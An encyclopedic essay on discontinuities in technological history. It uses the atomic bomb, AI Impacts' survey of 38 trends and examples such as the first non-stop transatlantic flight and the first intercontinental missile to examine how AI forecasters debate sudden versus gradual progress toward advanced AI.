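# Discontinuity in technological history: nuclear weapons, advanced AI and how to tell a threshold from a trend

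## The dispute, and why the atomic bomb is its standard case

In the history of technology, a discontinuity is a point where a technology departs so far from its earlier trend that anyone extrapolating from that trend would have been badly wrong. Discontinuities are rare, and most technologies improve a little at a time. The atomic bomb is the usual example of a discontinuity, and since 2008 people forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about whether advanced AI will be another.

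The bomb gives some support to both sides. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective per kilogram as TNT. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, by the AI forecaster Katja Grace (2015), reports that the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT by 1945 and 5 million times as effective by 1960. Yet the atomic bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki caused destruction comparable to what its bombers had already done to Tokyo with incendiaries in a single night in spring 1945. Energy per kilogram had risen thousands of times over without a similar rise in destruction per raid.

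### Metrics, trends and two kinds of break

A metric is a quantity that tracks a technology over time, such as explosive energy per kilogram. Its past values form a trend, and extrapolating means extending that trend on the assumption that whatever drove it will continue as before. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a metric well above the extrapolated value. The size of the jump is the number of years the old trend would have needed to reach the same level. In 2007, for instance, computer chess made a little over five years of progress at once.

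Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate allows chess ratings to be compared with explosives. The resulting figure doesn't show whether the old trend was treated as a straight line or as a constant percentage change. Someone has to choose, and AI Impacts, a project that studies past technologies for clues about AI, openly relies on judgment to do so. It excludes metrics that start from zero, because even a trivial change, such as a new brand's first scooter raising the number of such scooters from zero to one, would count as infinitely many years of progress.

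A jump in level differs from a change in growth rate. Suppose a metric has doubled every ten years and now stands at 1. If a new product lifts it to 8 overnight and the old pace then resumes, the metric has jumped three doublings, a discontinuity of thirty years. The growth rate changes instead if the doubling time falls from ten years to two, with no single product standing out.

| Years later | Old trend | Jump to 8, then the old pace | No jump, doubling every two years |
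|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 9.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 20 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

The jump stays ahead for seven and a half years, then falls behind permanently. An observer in year two would see the jump as a huge break and the other case as a promising upturn, and would probably rank them in the wrong order.

How abrupt a change of pace looks also depends on the time span of the graph. World output over the last ten thousand years fits one accelerating curve. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives this as an example of a history that can be called continuous, because it follows a single trend, or discontinuous, because the Industrial Revolution appears suddenly on a scale of millennia.

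Whether the bomb counts as a discontinuity also depends on the metric. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the bomb's jump in energy per kilogram at about seven thousand years of earlier progress, but finds no clear gain in cost. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 to manufacture per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. The evidence is thin, and the comparison favors TNT because its price covers only the explosive, while the bomb's covers the whole weapon.

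A reader commenting on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that people had gone looking for a metric on which the break disappears, when the important fact was that physics allows an explosive about a million times as energy-dense as a chemical one. The objection has some force, but there were good reasons to use cost. Armies pay for destruction, and some theories of gradual progress predict smooth improvement in cost much more firmly than in energy density, so cost is a stronger test of those theories. The rough parity in cost also did not last. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, estimates that nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950, though he invited readers to correct the estimate.

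### From fission to the intercontinental missile

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained the result as nuclear fission. A splitting atom releases energy and neutrons, which can split further atoms. When enough suitable material is in one place, an amount called the critical mass, each fission causes on average at least one more and the chain reaction sustains itself. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved this in a pile of uranium and graphite in December 1942.

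By then the United States had begun the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build a bomb. The project cost about $26 billion in 2014 dollars, according to one of the estimates AI Impacts cites, and about 90% of that went on building factories and producing fissile material. The first test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

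The American monopoly lasted until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. In November 1952 the United States detonated the first full-scale hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen. It yielded about ten megatons, several hundred times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb based on the same principle in 1955. In August 1957 it flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a warhead to another continent in about half an hour. The combination people now think of as "the bomb" therefore took twelve years to develop, and only the first step, the fission bomb of 1945, departed from the earlier trend in explosives.

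Even so, no other measured case rivals that first step. The next most interesting one Grace (2015) had found was a new class of superconductors in 1986, which raised the temperature at which materials conduct without resistance by the equivalent of about 150 years of progress. Physics accounts for much of the difference between the two cases. As Christiano observes, there are few kinds of stored energy, and the gap between chemical and nuclear is huge, so engineers had few intermediate products to build. The Manhattan Project also had an unmistakable finish. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) note that nobody could doubt whether the bomb worked and that it affected the world at once, and they argue that AI will have neither feature.

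### What there is to measure in AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts them repeatedly until the program does well on a huge body of examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could do more or less any intellectual task a person can, although definitions vary widely.

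Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions or programming problems. Once models answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, scores can barely rise, however much better the next model is. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many tests into a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses the results of many models on overlapping tests to estimate jointly how hard each test is and how able each model is, which puts old and new models on the same scale. Unlike joules, points on such an index have no physical meaning, so a rise of five points is large or small only in comparison with the pace before it.

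The index also fails to measure whatever its tests leave out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, stressed this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their example was GPT-4, an OpenAI model that reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the American bar exam. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, so the score is weak evidence that a model can practise law.

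### How the question reached AI

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the central idea in 1965, in a passage that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the process is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

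The argument in its present form dates from late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that this would work. Tools help to improve other tools all the time, but by his count no more than three bursts of such improvement in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart meant all of these as a way to build better tools, but he lost most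 of his funding within a few years. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

Yudkowsky answered in *Recursion, Magic* that a computer gave Engelbart's people perhaps a 10% advantage on some problems, and that the mouse did not design better mice. His deeper objection was to Hanson's use of history. He argued that every past growth curve comes from a world in which the thing doing the improving, first natural selection and then the human brain, stayed almost fixed. An AI that could redesign itself would not stay fixed, so he saw no reason to extend the old curves past that point. Hanson also expected dramatic change. He reasoned from farming and industry to a next transition after which, by Yudkowsky's account, the economy would double about once a month. But he doubted that one small team or one machine would get far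 ahead of everyone else.

Grace brought historical evidence to the dispute. AI Impacts published its nuclear case study on 31 December 2014, then collected other abrupt advances to learn how often technologies jump. It concluded that large jumps are very rare and that no argument it had seen made AI a convincing exception, but it considered the question open.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) then gave the gradual view its best-known modern statement. Christiano argued that people usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself, so slightly worse AI should already be transforming the world by the time AGI arrives. By his test, a takeoff is "slow" if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He put its recent doubling time at about twenty years.

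In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor took the gradual view much further. They classed AI with electricity and the internet, and expected its economic effects to take decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that a loop of self-improvement would begin within two to ten years and make such limits irrelevant. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, May 2026) described the most urgent disagreements over AI policy as disagreements about how normal the technology is. Thompson also reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028. Officials had meanwhile adopted the nuclear comparison. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes the US Department of Energy calling AI "the next Manhattan Project".

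### Five claims that share a word

Much of this argument runs together claims that can be true or false separately. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, broke the idea of a technological singularity into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and pointed out that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the first and third while rejecting the second. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated the sudden emergence of AGI from an explosive aftermath, two ideas that people tended to treat as a package. For comparing AI with the bomb, five claims need to stay apart:

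- A jump on a metric. One advance lands far above the earlier trend.
- A sudden new ability. A system becomes useful for something it could not do before, even if everything underneath improved smoothly. This can happen at an entry threshold, a minimum on one dimension without which performance on another counts for nothing. A driverless car may notice cyclists better than any human, but that helps nobody until the car is safe enough for the road.
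- A new growth rate. A metric goes on improving at a different pace, with or without a jump.
- Self-sustaining feedback. A process produces more of itself strongly enough to continue without outside input.
- New rules of conflict. The technology changes which outcomes and strategies are possible at all, as when victory in a major war stops being available to either side. The general name for this is a regime change.

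Ordinary explosives already have this feedback, since TNT, as Grace points out, also explodes through a chain reaction, though a chemical one. The leap of 1945 came from the move to nuclear energy, and critical mass explains very little of it. The fact that a small lump of uranium does nothing is not the only reason weak nuclear explosives are missing from the record, because nobody knew before 1938 that concentrating uranium mattered. Even if the weapons had strengthened gradually from then until 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

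The Industrial Revolution is nearly the reverse case. Kapoor and Narayanan put average annual growth below 3%, which was extraordinary because it continued for decades. The bomb had no similar effect on the economy, which Christiano describes as growing at roughly the same rate now as in 1945. It is harder to say whether, and when, the bomb changed the rules of conflict. Christiano thought a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive. Several of his readers answered that the United States had such a lead and could not have used it, because it had fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948 and slow aircraft to carry them.

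The claims people make about AI do not divide neatly into fast and slow. Yudkowsky relies on feedback and expects the other breaks to follow from it. Christiano expects a new growth rate that is enormous by historical standards, but denies that it has to begin with a jump. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but deny that the economy would keep up. A large jump on a capability index next year would count considerably against Christiano's view but hardly at all against Narayanan and Kapoor's.

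## Sudden jumps above a measured trend

The claim that a metric jumped is the easiest of these to check, since it takes only a list of past records and a way to extend their trend. Most of the evidence on how often such jumps happen comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020. They counted a new record as a discontinuity if it arrived at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and as a large one if it was at least a hundred years ahead.

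### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made a sudden jump, then had to decide what to measure, which was difficult because one invention can change many things. A better cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, could raise the amount each worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, or change the number of workers who get hurt. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists several more possible metrics. In practice, the choice depended heavily on which data the researchers could find. They excluded metrics that someone could contrive to show a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries from one shop to one street over the period when a household there discovered that the shop had the cheapest seltzer.

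Next they calculated the rate of past progress. They assumed either a straight line or constant percentage growth unless the data very clearly followed something else, and they mostly did not look for better-fitting curves. They averaged the rate over the period from an early record to the last one before the candidate. One surprising record did not change what they expected next, but after two in a row they treated the faster pace as the new trend.

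Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the metric had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years, just short of a large one. If the researchers had instead assumed constant percentage growth, at a third of one percent a year, the discontinuity would have been about 81 years. Because the researchers subtract the elapsed time, a record that stands for a century and then rises only to where the trend would have put it does not count as a discontinuity.

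In the last step, a researcher judged whether the trend before each discontinuity was clear enough that the new point fell outside any plausible continuation of it. If so, AI Impacts called the discontinuity robust. For example, the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen when the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, around 2650 BC. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) classifies that jump as robust. The next pyramid, at Meidum, was also far ahead of the calculated trend, but the paper does not classify it as robust because the trend after Djoser was fairly unclear.

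### The bomb's seven thousand years

For explosives the metric is the relative effectiveness factor, meaning the number of kilograms of TNT that release as much energy as one kilogram of the explosive. In Grace's round figures it rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then reached about 4,500 in 1945. AI Impacts treated the earlier progress as constant percentage growth. On a logarithmic scale such growth is a straight line, so the calculation comes down to dividing one logarithm by another:

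- Past growth: log₁₀(2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.602 in 1,000 years, or 0.000602 a year.
- The leap: log₁₀(4,500 ÷ 2) = 3.352.
- Years of past progress in the leap: 3.352 ÷ 0.000602 ≈ 5,570.

Put another way, explosives had doubled in effectiveness about once every 500 years, and the bomb was worth eleven doublings at once.

The result falls short of the seven thousand years that AI Impacts reports because the inputs are rounded. AI Impacts' series covers 1,142 years, from 800 to 1942, and the best chemical explosive was a little less than twice as effective as TNT. If it was 1.8 times as effective, the same calculation gives just under 7,000 years. Other assumptions about past progress change the result more. One uses the 20% gain in conventional explosives that *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* reports for the century before 1945.

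| Assumed past progress | Size of the 1945 jump |
|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years, constant percentage | about 5,600 years |
| From 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,142 years, constant percentage | about 7,000 years |
| 20% per century, the pace just before 1945 | about 4,200 years |
| From 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years, straight line | about 3 million years |

So there was clearly a jump, but its size is very uncertain. AI Impacts also left out gunpowder, the earliest point in the series, and still got a jump of more than three thousand years. If anything, the method slightly understates the jump, because the bomb's weight includes its casing and machinery while the figures for chemical explosives cover only the explosive.

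Chemists would never have caught up, because chemical bonds do not hold that much energy, so none of these numbers is a forecast of a catch-up date.

### The gap between chemical and nuclear energy

An atom of uranium-235 releases about 200 million electronvolts when it splits (an electronvolt is a unit of energy suited to single atoms). A molecule of TNT releases about ten, so the ratio per reaction is around twenty million. The ratio per kilogram is similar because the atom and the molecule weigh almost the same. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) took the following figures from a longer table of stored energy.

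| Material | Kind of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | nuclear fission | 80,620,000 |
| Tritium | nuclear decay | 583,529 |
| Compressed hydrogen | chemical | 142 |
| Petrol | chemical | 44.4 |
| TNT | chemical | 4.6 |
| Gunpowder | chemical | 3 |

Her table has no entries between hydrogen and tritium, which differ by a factor of about four thousand. The 1945 bomb crossed that gap despite being very inefficient. By weight, it was 4,500 times as effective as TNT, while pure uranium, fully split, would have been more than 17 million times as effective. The bomb fell short of that because most of its weight was not fuel and most of the fuel did not split. By these figures, an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT requires the complete fission of only about one kilogram of material, but the weapon that produced it weighed more than four tons.

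However, a large physical advantage does not guarantee that a technology's first products will be much better than existing ones. Jet engines can push a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to overtake piston-engine cars were only slightly faster, and jet cars then kept improving. The laser is a closer comparison to the bomb. Rick Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, written for AI Impacts, describes the laser's basic advantage over other light sources as at least as large as the bomb's over chemical explosives. Yet the first laser could not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.

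In 2015 Grace argued that the first atomic bomb was powerful because critical mass ruled out weak nuclear bombs. A reader replied that weak ones are easy to get. A bomb made from the plutonium in power reactors tends to go off early and blow itself apart, with a yield of less than a thousand tons of TNT, and the United States later fielded a warhead, the Davy Crockett, with a yield of about ten tons. This objection is good for total force but weaker for energy per kilogram because, as another reader pointed out, the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons on that measure.

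Korzekwa's explanation is that the bomb material was scarce and expensive. Laser builders could afford a useless first model, but the Hiroshima bomb contained, by his rough figure, a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which was too much to spend on a demonstration. His critic answered that the Hiroshima bomb was itself the crude version, since it had hardly any moving parts and still outclassed every conventional bomb. Korzekwa accepted this as a fair point. Both explanations are probably partly right. The physics made even a crude bomb enormously powerful, and the price of the material gave the designers a reason to solve the practical problems before testing anything.

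The same critic argued that nobody should have been looking at graphs of explosives. Early in the twentieth century, a physicist could have used precise measurements of atomic masses to estimate roughly how much energy was available in uranium, which no trend line could have shown. The critic was right about the amount of energy, but physicists could not have used the masses to predict when the jump would come or, before the discovery of fission in 1938, to find a way of releasing the energy quickly.

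### The same bombs, measured in dollars

Grace (2015) compared explosives by cost in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, and the bomb shows no clear gain on that measure. The comparison uses the following figures from AI Impacts, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
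| Early atomic bombs, average with development costs | $111,000 |
| 3,000 weapons in an American plan of 2013 | $400 |

With development costs included, the early bombs look ten times as expensive as TNT for the same explosive yield, but every figure in the table is flawed. The $16,800 comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb had cost, and the pilot answered, "About $25 million." AI Impacts converted this to $335 million in 2014 dollars and divided it by the bomb's yield of 20,000 tons. The average spreads $20 billion, the lower of two estimates for the Manhattan Project, over the nine bombs built by the end of 1946. The higher estimate of $26 billion would raise the average to about $144,000 per ton. The TNT price comes from American appropriations papers 25 years older than the bomb. The $400 is also doubtful, because some of the 3,000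 weapons may have been refurbished rather than new.

AI Impacts also had no longer-term price record to compare the bomb with, so it could not calculate a discontinuity in cost. It concluded only that nuclear weapons were probably not surprisingly cheap. American planners had come to see them as cheap by 1950, but a Brookings Institution study quoted by AI Impacts found that nobody had validated that assumption.

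The jump in energy per kilogram still matters despite these weak data, because different groups care about different metrics. An aircraft that can lift a few tons cannot carry 20,000 tons of TNT at any price, so for an air force the new bomb did in one load what had taken thousands. A treasury concerned with the cost of a given amount of destruction had much less reason to notice a break in 1945.

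### Thirty-eight trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, including explosive effectiveness. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. The 88 discontinuities of this size came from 63 events, since one event can raise several metrics. Most were in trends too irregular for the departure to mean much, and only ten events produced a large robust discontinuity.

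| Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
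| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The superconductor in the last row was the second of the new class. The first, a year earlier, shocked theorists but was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend.

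Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had large robust discontinuities. These jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress averaged across all the trends, and 38% in the trends that had at least one. About 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities. Grace wrote in 2020 that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She had read too much into the difficulty of finding good examples, and her team later came across many discontinuities without particularly looking for them.

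Most of the jumps were in product features. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely each measured the purpose of the activity. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is something good that is not the main purpose. A performance measure, such as cotton cleaned per person per day, approximates the purpose, and a value measure also takes account of the cost. The 16 trends in product features contained 73 of the 88 discontinuities, or 4.6 each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The six trends in product performance had two discontinuities in total, neither large.

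A technology can jump above its trend on one measure as soon as somebody badly wants it to. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells about 25 miles high, when the best earlier gun on record had reached about one. It carried a small payload, was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and needed frequent new barrels, but it was built to frighten Parisians. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time and had not been worth building. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, never filled its holds, and later laid the second telegraph cable. As far as Grace could tell, it existed because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. The bomb partly fits this pattern, since it brought a jump in energy per kilogram but no visible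 jump in energy per dollar. However, air forces cared far more about energy per kilogram than anyone in 1918 cared about altitude.

AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity from several famous inventions. Penicillin did not change the American trend in deaths from syphilis, one of its key early uses. Deaths fell fastest slightly before the drug was widely used, and an earlier treatment was already nicknamed the "magic bullet". Penicillin mainly made the cure less unpleasant, an improvement for which nobody kept statistics. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the data are dubious, and two obscure earlier gins look like bigger jumps. Particle accelerator energy and telecommunications capacity both rose smoothly.

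Two of the null results concern AI. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012 and helped set off the current AI boom, was also only a few years ahead. The trend before AlexNet consisted of two years of contest results, which is very little to measure a break against.

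### What the counts can bear

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its 32% does not describe technology in general, and it calls its figures a loose upper bound. Discover magazine reported that the project was offering between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples of abrupt progress, and it has yet to investigate about fifty of the suggestions it received. However, AI Impacts studied some trends over only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace thought more work might change the list of ten by one or two entries, and said she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

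She left open what a more random sample would look like. *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, comes closest to an answer. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no interest in the question. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the sample. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large robust jump, which would leave four of the 50, or 8%.

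Sempere, however, judged each technology by reading about it, mostly on Wikipedia, without measuring its progress. Some of his big cases would fail a test for jumps. For example, he includes the transistor because of a later design that, by his own account, was worse than its rivals in its first years. That describes a technology that improved faster, not one that arrived far ahead. An AI Impacts researcher compared the two studies and found eight technologies in both. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, while AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Sempere replied that three out of eight is consistent with a true rate of 32%. With only eight cases, however, many other rates would fit too. The random sample supports the view that AI Impacts' figure is too high for technologies in general, but does not show by how much.

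Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate also makes them easy to find on slow trends and nearly impossible to find on fast ones. Explosives had doubled in effectiveness once in 500 years, so a chemical explosive just 15% better than the last would have counted as a hundred-year discontinuity. On a metric that doubles every two years, a hundred-year jump requires fifty doublings at once, an improvement of about a thousand trillion times. The atomic bomb's improvement of more than two thousand times would count as only 22 years of progress on such a trend.

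This weakens the null results for AI considerably. In the discussion of Sempere's study, one reader imagined a secret American project that had spent a trillion dollars on AI when the largest known projects cost around $100 million. He calculated that, at the rate the computing power used in AI was then growing, a project ten thousand times larger than its rivals would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, which is too little for AI Impacts to record as a discontinuity of any size.

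The choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of unit. If ships were growing steadily, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But British warships, which AI Impacts used as the comparison because it had no full series for the largest ships, grew more like a hyperbola. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and the discontinuities in the warship trends disappear. The ship could hardly have been further ahead, because the curve predicted ships of unlimited size only about that many years later. The hyperbola fits the past better, but it would have made an absurd forecast, since no such ships appeared and on many measures it took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than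 the *Great Eastern*.

Sempere independently checked the same ship, the *Great Eastern*, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He found that it was not quite twice as long as its predecessors and that a longer ship did not appear until 1899, 41 years later. He also measured how long people took to travel around the world, and calculated each jump twice, once from the time itself and once from its logarithm.

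| Record for going around the world | From the time itself | From the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1870, liners and trains | 740 years | 1,986 years |
| 1931, aircraft | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| 1961, Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 1 year | 27.5 years |

Extending the trend in journey times as a straight line puts the first human spaceflight barely ahead of schedule. The same line would soon have predicted negative journey times, which is a good reason to prefer a logarithmic scale here. The choice between the two is not always this clear.

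AI Impacts defends its method partly by saying that it keeps to two simple curves because, with enough freedom, somebody can find a curve that fits any jump. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, adds that the project was mainly trying to describe what had happened, which can give a different result from measuring how wrong a forecaster at the time would have been. For example, with the later voyages included, the progress of Atlantic steamships clearly followed a straight line, and the first non-stop flight was centuries ahead of that trend. To someone watching at the time, progress could have looked exponential, in which case the forecast would have missed by much less.

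The second telegraph cable is a stranger case. The first had taken 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks. Anyone making predictions afterwards would have asked how soon somebody would pay for a cable that worked normally, and a trend line through past records does little to answer that question. Yet measured against that line, the second cable was 1,335 years ahead, so it is one of the ten entries on the list. Korzekwa accepted such odd results because a description of the data is easier to reuse and to compare across technologies, and doesn't require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought.

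The broadest objection is that the exercise can prove whatever its author likes. "Zoom in far enough and any curve looks smooth," wrote the critic who had attacked the use of explosive graphs, and he applied this even to a sudden takeoff of AI. If humanity survived one, he expected that somebody would later plot each generation of the self-improving program, show that it was only a modest advance on the one before, and announce that there had been no discontinuity. A reader of Sempere's study made the related point that continuity can depend on the observer. European dockyards built gradually larger ships, but he doubted that this growth was continuous from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan.

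Korzekwa replied that he was not proposing a law. He wrote that new technologies usually arrive in a certain way and that nuclear weapons did not, for reasons that are visible in hindsight and should make people more worried about AGI. The results also count against the charge that the method can only find smooth trends, because AI Impacts applied roughly the same rules to 38 trends and found discontinuities in 20. The critic's point does hold against anyone who picks the metric, the interval between measurements or the curve after seeing the data, whether they want to find a smooth trend or a jump.

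## How steady improvement can produce a sudden new ability

Some of the largest jumps on AI Impacts' list happened without a jump in the underlying technology. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. The record speed for crossing the Atlantic rose by as much as it would have in about 350 years at the old rate. It rose so much because an aircraft could finally fly far enough to make the crossing, not because aircraft had suddenly become faster.

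### Aircraft and the width of the Atlantic

Ships had held the record until then. Liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years, and they competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. By 1909 the record average was about 30 miles an hour. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had roughly the same top speed, so with enough range it would have been at most about six years ahead of the ships. But early aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. That distance was an entry threshold, so sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed had no effect on the Atlantic record until an aircraft could fly that far. The gains then entered the record all at once, when Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots (about 122 miles an hour), about four times the liners' best.

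AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) treats the 1919 transatlantic flight as support for the idea that jumps come from fundamentally new technology. A new kind of vehicle was necessary, but the organisation's airspeed figures suggest that it was not sufficient. Between 1903 and 1976, the airspeed record had only one discontinuity of more than ten years, and it came in 1956, 37 years after the flight.

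A few weeks before Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic nonstop, other aviators had crossed it in several hops. Their longest hop covered more than half the distance in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, much longer than a fast liner needed.

### The missile of 1957

Aircraft speed and range could improve separately. A ballistic missile's engine is off for most of its flight, so its speed when the engine stops largely determines how far it goes. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its maximum range is the square of that speed divided by the acceleration of gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it must reach about five kilometres a second, with a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the last jump before the missile came from a 1945 airliner that flew at 288 knots.

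The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, had to break the speed record by a huge margin to reach another continent at all. AI Impacts puts the jump at 500 years ahead of the trend, based on a best guess of 10,000 knots because it is unsure of the missile's exact speed. The uncertainty hardly matters, because a missile less than a hundred years ahead would have had a forward speed below 2,314 knots and come down within 300 kilometres.

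This jump was not inevitable, because if rockets had improved only as fast as aircraft, aircraft might have been flying at missile speeds by the time a rocket could reach another continent. But rockets were improving faster, and Grace argues that someone watching them could have forecast the jump. A forecaster in the early 1950s could have worked out that the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York would fall from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes once rockets were fast enough to reach another continent, and could have used the rocket trend to estimate roughly when. There was no such trend before the atomic bomb, because no weaker nuclear explosives came before it.

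### When two slopes and a minimum make a jump

Suppose mines use a pump that moves 100 litres a second, and its capacity doubles every 40 years. Engineers invent a new kind that moves only 50 litres a second but whose capacity doubles every five years. It also overheats after an hour, and a mine needs a pump that can run for 16 hours. Its running time doubles every five years too.

| Years from now | New pump: hours before overheating | New pump: litres a second | Old pump: litres a second | Best pump a mine can use |
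|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 109 | 109 |
| 10 | 4 | 200 | 119 | 119 |
| 15 | 8 | 400 | 130 | 130 |
| 20 | 16 | 800 | 141 | 800 |

In year 20 the best usable capacity jumps from 141 to 800, although every other column changes smoothly. That is two and a half doublings, which would have taken 100 years at the old pace.

This kind of jump happens only if the new technology is well ahead of the established one in performance by the time it meets the minimum. If it starts behind, it has to improve faster than the established technology, overtake it, and keep improving while still short of the minimum. The new pump overtakes the old one in capacity after 5.7 years but doesn't meet the minimum for another 14.3. Because it improves eight times as fast, each of those 14.3 years adds seven years to the jump, for a total of about 100. If mines had needed only two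 hours of running time, the new pump would have qualified in year five, slightly behind the old one, and nobody would have noticed a break.

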